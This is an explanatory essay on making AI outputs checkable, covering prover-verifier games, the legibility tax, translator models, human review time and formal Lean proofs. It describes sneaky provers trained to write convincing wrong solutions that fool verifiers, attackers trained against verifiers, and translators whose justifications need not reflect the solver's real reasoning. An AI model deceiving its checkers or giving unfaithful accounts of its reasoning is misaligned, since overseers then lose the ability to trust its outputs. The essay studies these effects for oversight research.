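Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without scratch paper or a calculator. They collected 15,983 judgments in the main study. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers paid for completed work and did not reveal whether a judgment was right. They left out problems for which a model's solutions were all correct or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round, so the results provide little information about the easiest and hardest ones.

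Training the prover for correctness alone made it good at solving the problems, but people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors as they did on less optimized solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably, where checking is most useful.

Over successive rounds of the game, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as those of the starting model, which had learned from derivations written by people. The prover's accuracy rose about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone, and Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

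The verifier also became harder to fool. In early rounds, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, but it needed more training steps each round. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate provers only to attack the verifier, and these too needed longer against verifiers from later rounds. In another test, the verifier scored a large set of solutions, half of them correct, and the one it scored highest was correct more often in later rounds.

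The wrong solutions also changed. An early one that scored highly was supposed to calculate how many glasses of lemonade a seller had left, but it speculated for several paragraphs about why he was selling lemonade. The error in a solution from round 3 is much harder to spot. In that problem, two roommates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution adds up the areas, divides the total by 400 to get 3.25, rounds up to 4 gallons and charges each roommate $100. Its only mistake is the division, which should give 2.875, so 3 gallons are enough and each roommate owes $75.

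It is unclear whether people miss such errors more often as the rounds go on. Kirchner and colleagues report that human accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over training, but this result comes from the pilot, which they consider potentially flawed, and either subtler errors or tired judges could explain the decline. The main study had no sneaky solutions, and its wrong solutions were unintended mistakes, so it is evidence that people can spot honest errors but not that they can spot deceptive ones.

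The verifier became harder to deceive during training, but people did not, if the pilot is right. That would be unsurprising, since the verifier trained on each new batch of deceptive solutions and the contractors did not. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to generate flawed solutions for training AI critics. But Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) warn in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one at least part of the time, and that the skill could carry over to manipulating people.

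### How large the verifier should be

The verifier stands in for a person, so its size relative to the prover matters. Kirchner and colleagues measured size by pretraining computation and found that training progressed similarly when the verifier's was between 1/1,000 and about 1/60 of the prover's.

With a verifier 1/10,000 of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced a weak, hard-to-read prover. In one problem, a girl is three times as old as a 3-year-old, and her father is five times as old as she is. The father's age is 45. The prover wrote repeatedly that it would define "useful concepts", switched to dollar amounts and answered 385.

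When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues think a verifier may be too weak to verify anything, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause in either case.

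Larger verifiers resisted attack better, within the range of sizes that worked. After the first round, no tested attack beat a verifier 1/100 the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. A verifier 1/1,000 the prover's size remained open to some attacks until round 4.

This complicates using a small model as a substitute for a person, because a company can enlarge its verifier whenever it enlarges its prover but can't do the same with its human reviewers. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility to small models carried over to people, and the theorem doesn't predict it. The experiments don't show whether it would still carry over as both models grow.

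### Rewarding only what convinces the verifier

A simpler scheme, which resembles ordinary training on human approval, drops the two roles and rewards the prover with the verifier's score alone. Kirchner and colleagues call it iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In each round they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, then added both correct and incorrect examples from the whole run to the verifier's training data.

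The verifiers generally resisted attack for longer in later rounds, and larger ones needed fewer rounds to become robust. But when the researchers trained other attackers against these verifiers using the role-based rewards, robustness rose in only some cases. Human judges were no more accurate on solutions from later rounds than on those from earlier rounds. That comparison also comes from the flawed pilot and covers only three rounds, so it is weak evidence that the scheme doesn't help people. Still, only the game with separate roles has reasonable evidence of a benefit for human readers.

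### What might carry over to other work

The 2024 experiment covers one set of easy problems, whose solutions follow fairly standard patterns and can mostly be checked with arithmetic. In harder mathematics or in programming, a judge may need to know a theorem or a software library that even clear writing can't fully explain in 45 seconds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest extending the method to both fields. They also note that testing hurried contractors is only one way to measure legibility.

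The method also works only where a model can put its reasons into words, which suits mathematics better than face recognition.

The most serious limit is that the procedure needs known answers to sort solutions for the verifier and to reward both roles, but people most need checkable outputs where no answer key exists. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be legible on many kinds of problems with known answers would stay legible on others, but they trained on a single dataset and did not test this. They suggest that, without labels, a verifier might rely on signals such as whether a model's answers are consistent. Consistency is a weaker guide than an answer key, because a model can be consistently wrong.

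Even with an answer key, the program that grades solutions for training checks only the final answer, while the contractors were told to judge the whole solution. A solution that reaches the right number through a false step therefore counts as correct. The verifier may learn to penalize false steps, since they usually lead to wrong answers, but the reward includes no penalty for a false step that leaves the final answer correct. A bad argument for a true conclusion is still a problem for a company that wants code or research it can build on.

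### One message or a conversation

In both the 2021 and the 2024 games, the prover sends one message and the verifier can't ask questions. Hammond and Adam-Day use the theory of interactive proofs to show that this limits what can be proved in the game. In that theory, a weak but trustworthy verifier questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover.

If the prover sends only one message and the verifier never accepts a false claim, the game can handle only problems in NP, the yes-or-no problems for which every yes has a short proof that a program can check quickly. If the verifier can ask several questions, choose them at random and tolerate a small chance of error, the game can handle every problem in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

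One of their experiments shows why questions help. The verifier must decide whether two small networks of points and lines have the same structure. It can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. If the prover can return a similar point, the networks probably match. In a one-message game, the prover never learns which point the verifier would have picked. Verifiers that could ask questions learned to recognize matching networks almost perfectly, while the other kinds of game did not improve performance on this task.

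Hammond and Adam-Day also found that the 2021 theorem depends on a verifier that never accepts a false claim. When they allowed some error, equilibria no longer matched reliable protocols. They constructed a small game in which a valid protocol is not an equilibrium, and argued that an equilibrium need not be a valid protocol either. They restored the match with a new game, in which the verifier can ask questions and both players' losses depend on the worst case instead of the average. But a model's worst case is hard to find, and ordinary training optimizes for the average. They proposed more advanced methods for closing this gap but did not use them in their experiments.

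The second experiment is closer to the sorting routine. A verifier had to decide whether a Python program met a written specification, and half of the programs contained a bug introduced by changing a few characters, typically seven. The provers were OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the verifiers were the smaller GPT-4o-mini. After eight rounds of training, every kind of game did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone, and games with questions and answers did best, with accuracy about 11% higher. But the verifier trained alone improved a great deal under a modified training scheme, so part of the games' advantage may come from a poorly trained baseline.

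A conversation also allows checks that don't depend on training. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, the verifier can choose its challenges at random and keep a private record, which makes it harder for a prover to prepare a misleading answer. When Sedoc and colleagues tried such conversations with an untrained verifier, the strong results on graduate-level questions came from chemistry and physics, where the verifier knew enough to sustain its challenges. Training on deceptive examples may teach a verifier to catch flawed arguments, but it probably can't supply subject knowledge that the verifier lacks.

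### Later tests of the 2024 result

Research on newer models gives some support to the finding that training for correctness makes solutions harder to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied 12 openly available models that write long chains of thought before they answer. They gave two much weaker models portions of each chain, from the first 2% up to the whole, and recorded how often those models then reached the right answer. The test covered 84,396 chains of thought on mathematics, science and law-school logic problems.

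More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weak models less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness. One exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate models and ranked first for helpfulness. The pattern fits what Kirchner and colleagues saw, since developers train such models largely for correct final answers. But the 12 models differ in many other ways that could explain it.

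The measure also uses only reasoning that ended in a right answer, so it can't show directly whether a weak model would reject a wrong argument. In a separate test, Roytburg and colleagues found that the measure gave some indication of how well weak models could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but less indication for questions that depend on facts.

Kim and Lee (2026) tested this more directly in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained openly available models in a similar game, with Meta's Llama 2 as the prover and Alibaba's Qwen2 as the verifier, using 16,000 grade-school problems. The game raised the prover's accuracy from 9.6% to 22.3%, again less than training for correctness alone, which raised it to 57.0%.

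The rerun had no human judges, so it doesn't test the more surprising claim, that legibility to a small model carries over to people. Its verifier had about a fifth as many weights as the prover. Weights and pretraining computation are different measures, but the two models were probably much closer in size than most of the pairs that worked in 2024. In a preliminary run with a smaller verifier, Kim and Lee saw little improvement in the readability of the solutions. They suspect that part of the accuracy loss came from giving the prover no room to reason before it wrote its proof.

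## How much capability is lost, and whether a separate explainer recovers it

Kirchner and colleagues measured their legibility tax as lost accuracy. A model trained in the prover-verifier game solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee read the 2024 results as showing about 60% accuracy for the first model and 80% for the second on grade-school mathematics. This comparison leaves out two other drawbacks of requiring checkable outputs. A checker must reject correct solutions that she can't judge, as happened to 22 of the 70 correct outputs in the example of 100. She also spends time on every output she checks.

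The 20-point accuracy gap can overstate what a company loses by using the model trained for legibility, because under the rule the company may use only the solutions that its checker accepts. Suppose she accepts 95% of the legible model's correct solutions. That model solves 60 of 100 problems, so the company can use 57 of its correct solutions. The other model solves 80, but if the checker accepts fewer than 71% of those solutions, the legible model gives the company more usable work. The 2024 human study doesn't directly give that acceptance rate, because it reported how well contractors judged a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions.

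### Buying accuracy back with computing

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who later co-wrote the 2024 paper, proposed a way to measure lost accuracy. An alignment tax is any extra cost of making an AI system aligned. Leike distinguishes three kinds: performance taxes, where the aligned model does worse than an unaligned one; development taxes, such as researchers' time and payments to human raters; and time-to-deployment taxes, which are delays before release. The legibility tax is a performance tax.

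Benchmark scores are hard to convert into money, so Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computing needed to cancel it. If the aligned model needs T% more computing at the time of use to match the unaligned model, the tax is T%. The extra computing can go to best-of-n, where the model attempts a problem n times and a selector picks one attempt. A model that always needs best-of-2 to match the unaligned model has a tax of 100%.

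If two attempts are independent and each succeeds 60% of the time, both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A perfect selector would therefore reach 84%, so doubling the computing would more than close the gap to 80%. The company could use less computing by making a second attempt only when the first fails. That happens on 40% of problems, so it would reach the same 84% with 40% more computing than a single attempt.

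Real attempts aren't independent, because some problems are harder for the model than others. If the model's chance p of solving a problem averages 0.6, two attempts with perfect selection succeed on 0.84 − Var(p) of the problems, where Var(p) is the variance of p across problems. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The variance is 0.09, so two attempts reach only 75%. Three attempts reach about 83%, which means a tax of 200%. If the model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, more attempts don't help. In the 2024 study, a model's solutions were either all correct or all wrong on about a third of the problems in each round, which suggests that this variation matters.

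Selectors also make mistakes. With two independent attempts, both are correct 36% of the time and exactly one is correct 48% of the time. If the selector picks the correct answer from a mixed pair with probability a, the final accuracy is 0.36 + 0.48a. Reaching 80% requires a ≈ 0.92, while random guessing (a = 0.5) leaves accuracy at 60%. The verifiers that Kirchner and colleagues trained got better at selecting over the rounds, but that test used only problems with enough correct solutions, so there was always one to find.

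Adding more selectors may help less than it seems to, because selectors that notice the same problems probably also miss the same ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9% of comparisons, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. Most of the criticisms that only the AI reviewers raised were correct, so the overlap alone doesn't indicate error.

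If the selector is a person, best-of-2 also doubles her reading, and the company pays in her time as well as in computing.

Leike seems to make a slip in another example. He puts the tax at 4 × 10% = 40% for a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks. But best-of-4 adds only three attempts to the original one, so the extra computing is 3 × 10% = 30%. He counts only the extra attempt when he puts the tax for best-of-2 at 100%. The 40% would be right if the model first attempted every task once and then made four fresh attempts at 10% of them.

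Competition between companies makes even a small performance tax hard to accept, but Leike thinks the tax matters less when AI systems do alignment research, which doesn't have to compete in a market. Suppose the computing for alignment research on a new system would cost 1% as much as developing the system. A 1,000% tax would raise this to 11%, which can still be affordable. Leike adds that the calculation fails if each generation of systems has a much higher tax than the one before. Alignment research is also among the tasks where human judgement is least reliable, so the argument favors accepting a large tax to make that research legible. It doesn't show that legibility is achievable, because whoever selects the outputs needs some way to tell a good research result from a bad one.

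### Splitting the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their own measurement was too pessimistic. Their prover had to work out the problem and justify the answer in the same text. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best, and training another to turn its working into something people can check. Kim and Lee built a system of this kind, in which the second model is a translator, meaning that it rewrites a finished solution in checkable form and keeps the answer. The procedure is:

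1. Train a solver for correctness alone. It earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Its weights then stay fixed.
2. Collect 16 of its solutions to each problem. One half of the 16,000 problems is for training the verifier, and the other half is for training the translator.
3. Train the verifier to predict whether a rewritten solution has the correct answer.
4. Train the translator in two roles. In the faithful role, it has to write a convincing solution with the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it has to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. The sneaky translator also receives the correct answer, so that it doesn't have to solve the problem to know what to avoid.
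5. Return the translator and verifier to their starting weights and repeat, giving the verifier a mixture of old and new translations in which each round counts twice as much as the one before.

"Faithful" here means only that the translation ends in the same answer as the solver's text, not that it reflects the solver's reasoning.

The split also requires a different definition of checkability. The completeness condition of 2024 required the prover to solve every problem. Kim and Lee consider this unnatural, because a model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs of the answers it gets right. Using the earlier notation, with π for the system that produces the solution and v for the verifier's score, their conditions are:

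- Completeness: for every problem x, if correct(x, π(x)) = 1, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every possible solution z′, if correct(x, z′) = 0, then v(x, z′) = 0.

Completeness now concerns only correct solutions, so a system that is right 57% of the time can satisfy it if the verifier accepts all of its correct solutions. Soundness is now broader and covers every wrong solution anyone could write, not only those from one family of models.

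Their theorem is the counterpart of the 2024 one. A verifier and a faithful translator form a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium with some sneaky translator if and only if the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier and translator satisfy completeness and soundness.

Much of the proof carries over from the 2024 theorem. In addition, the faithful translator gains nothing by changing an answer, because the reward ranks keeping the answer above being convincing.

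In the new case, the solver is wrong, so a translator that keeps its answer has to argue for a wrong one. Both translators can then succeed only by fooling the verifier. A sound verifier scores both at 0, and neither can do better.

Like the 2024 theorem, this one sets no limit on anyone's ability, so it doesn't cover the hardest case for oversight. In that case, a translator can't help because the answer is right but has no argument that a limited checker could follow.

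### What the experiment found

Kim and Lee tested their models on 1,024 new problems. The solver answered 57.0% correctly, and the solver with its translator answered 56.9%, a difference of one problem. In the ordinary game, where one model both solves and explains, accuracy had reached only 22.3%.

The near-perfect recovery is unsurprising, because the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and tell it to end with that answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. There is little evidence that the translations are easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, so the verifier had become more robust. The faithful translator's solutions also became shorter and more structured. But no person judged any of them, which Kim and Lee say they regret.

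One of Kim and Lee's samples gives some reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver must find the total. It multiplies, adds, and answers 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's version gives 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then states the answer as 168 without adding the two numbers. The sneaky translator's version has the same two steps but states the answer as 126. The faithful version is much shorter and more direct, as Kim and Lee say, but it omits the addition, the one step that separates the correct answer from the wrong one. Any adult can supply the missing sum, but in harder work the checker may not be able to fill the gap.

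The models were small and old, and the problems were again grade-school arithmetic. A solver built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 already writes mostly readable solutions, so the translator never received thousands of words of abbreviated or disordered reasoning.

The ordinary game may also have done so badly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, while the translator can use the solver's text as rough working. A better comparison would let a single model reason freely before writing a proof, and reward it only for the proof. If that model came close to 57%, the benefit would come from the rough working, and a separate translator would be unnecessary.

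Another possible cause is that one network plays both roles in the ordinary game. Kirchner and colleagues saw the helpful prover's accuracy drop at the end of each round and suspected that learning to write wrong solutions in the sneaky role caused the drop. A solver whose weights stay fixed can't lose accuracy this way. The rerun may also have been a weak version of the game, since it achieved only about a quarter of the accuracy gain from training for correctness, while the 2024 game achieved about half.

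The experiment suggests only that keeping the solver out of the game protects its accuracy, which is almost true by construction, and that training a translator against a verifier is stable enough to run for eight rounds. The translator adds computation that Leike's measure would include, since a second model has to read each solution and write another. If the solver writes 10,000 words of working and the translator writes 1,000, the translator adds only about 10% more writing, much less than always making two attempts would add.

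### What the translator does with wrong answers

The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator kept nearly all of its answers, so more than four in ten translations were clear arguments for wrong answers. The verifier in the theorem rejects all of these, but in practice a person reads them, and people accept more wrong answers when an explanation comes with them.

Kim and Lee changed the reward in their experiments to discourage this. The translator writes four versions of a solution, and the verifier's scores are adjusted so that they average 0 and have a standard spread of 1. Any version that changes the solver's answer earns −2, and so does any version that scores below average. For the others, the reward depends on whether the solver was right. Suppose the four versions all keep the solver's answer:

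| Adjusted score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.3 | −2 | −2 |

This reward doesn't train a translator to make errors easy to see. When the solver is wrong, the most convincing version earns less than a mildly convincing one, as it should. But both always earn more than the two least convincing versions, because the adjusted score can't exceed about 1.7 with four versions. The translator also gains nothing by correcting the mistake, since it loses 2 points for changing the answer.

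When a translator can't justify an answer, it would be more useful for it to mark the step it couldn't reconstruct or return no proof. Under the checkability requirement, a missing proof leads to a rejection, which is the right outcome for a wrong answer. Training for this would need a reward for admitting failure, but if that reward were too easy to earn, the translator would also give up on correct answers. The paper doesn't report how often the verifier accepted the faithful translator's versions of wrong answers, which is the figure a company would most want to know.

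### A justification is not a record of how the answer was found

The translator is instructed to use the solver's reasoning, but its reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score. If the solver's reasoning is too poor to use, the translator can invent a cleaner argument for the same answer without lowering its reward. Readers therefore can't rely on the translator's text to show how the solver reached its answer.

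Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made a similar objection to the common practice of training a simpler model to imitate a complicated model's predictions and presenting it as an explanation. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. The simpler model can also match the original's predictions while relying on different information.

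Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS and included race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that doesn't. COMPAS may not depend on race except through those correlations.

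The objection is weaker for a translated proof, because a reader can check a mathematical argument line by line, and if every line holds, the answer is right no matter how the solver found it. A prediction about a defendant can't be proved this way. A reader can judge the score only by what went into it, so an explanation that misstates this is worthless. A translator therefore suits problems where an argument can establish the answer.

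Code falls in between. A translator given the compressed sorting routine could rewrite it in plain form, with each pass named, for the company to install. The plain version would be easy to check, but it might lose the speed the company asked for. Or the translator could leave the routine alone and write an argument for why it sorts. The reviewer would then have to check both that the argument is sound and that it describes this routine, and she could easily accept a fluent argument about a different one.

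### The time that checking takes

More computing doesn't shorten the time a person needs to read an output, and reading time seems to be the largest of the three losses for many kinds of office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, collected tasks from 44 occupations that take an experienced professional about seven hours on average. Reviewing an AI system's attempt takes a little under two hours.

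In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates that if an expert reviews every output, review time alone caps the speed-up from OpenAI's GPT-5 at 3.6 times. OpenAI had announced that frontier models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but its paper estimated a speed-up of 1.12 to 1.39 times when experts review the outputs and redo the work that fails. A model that fails less often would bring the speed-up closer to 3.6 times but couldn't exceed that unless review also became faster, and legible outputs are one way to speed up review.

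Lijo models how long a sensible worker checks. Let q be the share of drafts that contain an error, κ the average time it takes to find an error, R the time to repair it, and c the loss in minutes from an error she misses. If she minimizes the expected total minutes, she checks for κ ln(q/q†) minutes, where q† = κ/(c − R), and she doesn't check at all if q is below q†. As long as she checks, errors get through at the rate q†, which doesn't depend on q. In this model, a more accurate AI system therefore saves her time without reducing the rate of missed errors, unless she stops checking. Making errors quicker to find, which lowers κ, does reduce that rate.

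Legibility should lower κ, so the model can weigh lost accuracy against saved time. Take error rates of 20% and 40%, matching the accuracies of 80% and 60%, and Lijo's illustrative values of 10 minutes for a repair and 600 for a missed error. Suppose that legibility cuts κ from 5 minutes to 2.5:

| Expected minutes per draft | Trained for correctness | Trained for legibility |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 15.8 | 11.4 |
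| Repair | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Cost of missed errors | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Total | 22.8 | 17.9 |

The legible model does better, even though it is wrong twice as often, as long as a repair takes less than about 34 minutes. Beyond that, the more accurate model does better because the worker spends too much time redoing the legible model's bad drafts. Nobody has measured how far training for legibility lowers κ, and the halving here is only an assumption.

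By the same formula, if finding an error takes two hours on average, q† is about 20%, so a worker who only wants to save time would use drafts unread even if one in five were wrong. The checkability requirement would have her reject them instead. Slow checking can therefore lead to the loss of correct work as well as time, since an output that takes too long to judge is opaque in practice.

Evidence for the model is limited. Lijo tested it with an AI reviewer, not with people, on short briefs containing figures from company filings. The reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common, but it switched abruptly between checking everything and checking little, whereas the formula predicts a gradual change. When Lijo told it that errors were one-tenth as common as they really were, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When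 told the true rate, it let none through.

### What happened when one company wrote code faster

The best measurement of checking in ordinary work comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI tools to double pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is added.

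By April 2026, ten months later, the company had reached the goal, with active developers opening an average of 44.3 pull requests each that month, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of human reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive review, meaning one with a comment written by a person, fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

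For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310. The number that received a substantive human review rose from about 39 to about 65, but the number without one rose fourfold, from 61 to about 245.

AI-written pull requests also took longer to review. After the 2025 announcement, the time from first human review to approval was about 20% longer than for other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers had more questions but did not find more to send back. He and colleagues consider the 20% figure conservative because the company had begun to approve some changes automatically. They also warn that the comparison shows only a correlation, since the changes labeled as AI-written may be particular kinds of work.

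Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. This doesn't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary, because reversals reveal only errors that somebody notices soon, and He and colleagues say that they miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually well placed, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound. The main lesson for the checkability requirement is that the company let programs do most of the checking instead of slowing down to match its reviewers.

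Surveys of developers are less precise but consistent with this. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of participants reported spending less time writing code by the second survey. Reviewing was the only one of six tasks for which the average answer did not indicate a saving. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 50.9% of respondents applied stricter scrutiny to AI-written pull requests than to human ones. When reviewing a colleague's code, 52.6% would sometimes trust the author's reasoning, but only 15.0% would trust AI output because it passed its tests. Respondents were also less likely to ask for clarification about AI-written code (50.0%) than about human code (70.9%), perhaps because the person who prompted the AI system often can't explain the code either.

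Other people deal with the burden by checking less thoroughly. Among the scientists in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% reported checking code by running it and 19.4% by reading it. Running the code gave the reviewer of the compressed sorting routine little information. Only 2.8% of the scientists asked the AI tool to explain its code, so few were using anything like a translator, although one was available at no extra cost.

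### Where legibility may cost nothing

Making a model legible may not always reduce its accuracy. For structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past arrests, Rudin calls it a myth that accurate prediction models must be hard to understand. She reports that complicated methods such as neural networks often do no better on such data than short lists of rules, once analysts have prepared the data well.

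Her example is again COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes predicts new arrests about equally well. The complexity even reduces accuracy through data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Understanding the models brought much larger gains, because the team could find errors in the data and false assumptions, correct them and try again. In that project, the more legible approach was also more accurate. Many published comparisons use a fixed data set, so they can't detect this advantage.

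*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later review that Rudin co-wrote, repeats that there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. It adds that there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity (using few rules or features), and that this trade-off is worst for extremely small models. Sparsity matters because human checkers have little time. A person with 45 seconds can't follow a transparent model with 200 rules, even if it is as accurate as a neural network.

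These findings don't transfer easily to language models. Written solutions to open-ended problems have no ready-made list of meaningful features, and Rudin grants that neural networks have brought major gains in fields such as computer vision. She also cares about a different property, whether people can check a model's calculation. With a three-rule model, anyone can confirm that the score follows from the rules and can argue about whether the rules are fair, but nobody can confirm that a particular defendant will be arrested again.

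Among language models, Kimi-K2-Thinking has so far come closest to avoiding a tradeoff between accuracy and helpful reasoning. It was the exception among the 12 models that Roytburg and colleagues compared. Its results show that the two can go together, but not how to achieve this.

Some ways of making code legible, such as comments and descriptive names, don't slow a program down, because the software that converts code into processor instructions discards them. For example, the comment that settled Justine's doubt about DeepMind's sorting code had no effect on the code's speed.

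## Proofs a computer can check but no person can read

The reviewer who can't follow the compressed sorting routine has an option that needs neither comments nor a plain rewrite. She can ask for a formal proof, written in a language that lets a program check every step. She would then read only the claim and leave the proof to the program. In Lean, the most popular such language among mathematicians, the claim takes two lines:

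```
theorem routine_sorts (l : List Nat) :
  (routine l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (routine l).Perm l
```

The first line covers every list l of whole numbers. The second means that the routine's output is in ascending order and (∧) contains exactly the same items as the input. Without the condition about items, a routine that always returned an empty list would satisfy the theorem. If the routine fails on lists of 1,000 items, the theorem is false and has no valid proof, so a proof would rule out failures that a thousand test runs could miss.

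### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that Lean works in two stages. A large program translates what the author wrote, including any shortcuts, into elementary logical steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks each step. For example, if one step establishes A and another establishes that A implies B, the kernel allows the conclusion B.

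Only the kernel has to be trustworthy. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) call the proofs the kernel receives untrusted, because the check doesn't depend on who wrote them. A kernel without bugs rejects every invalid proof, however capable its author, whereas the verifiers in prover-verifier games are at best sound against provers of one family. But the kernel is less complete than those verifiers, since it also rejects every correct argument that nobody has formalized.

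Formalizing proofs used to take too much labor to be practical for most work. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. People writing formal proofs can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 formalized theorems.

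*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, explains how to test a claim that Lean has checked a proof. Buzzard asks whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly the formal statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Programs can do most of that checking. He also asks whether the formal statement matches the intended one, which a person has to judge.

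Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's example of a faulty version is essentially this line:

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The statement looks right, but Lean's natural numbers (ℕ) include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so it is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because no proof of the statement will pass. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous. If the author added a condition that no numbers can meet, the statement would be trivially true, and the kernel would correctly accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended theorem.

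Checking the statement can be a lot of work. Buzzard describes a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the formal statement means, and when he wrote, he had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable evidence, since a garbled version would probably be false, but the method is supposed to rely on a person checking the statement.

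### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the zeta function in 1859. The function's zeros (the inputs at which it equals 0) are closely tied to the spacing of the prime numbers. Some zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the hypothesis one of seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution.

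On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website claiming that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code and published no version for human readers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

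Alpöge wrote that he is not yet expert in the parts of the proof Claude worked out, and that his description of them, which relies on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admitted to limited mastery of higher-rank automorphic forms, an advanced topic that the proof uses. He referred doubters to the Lean code and promised to write the argument up properly. Several outlets reported that a written version would fill 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later apologized for a joke about that figure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

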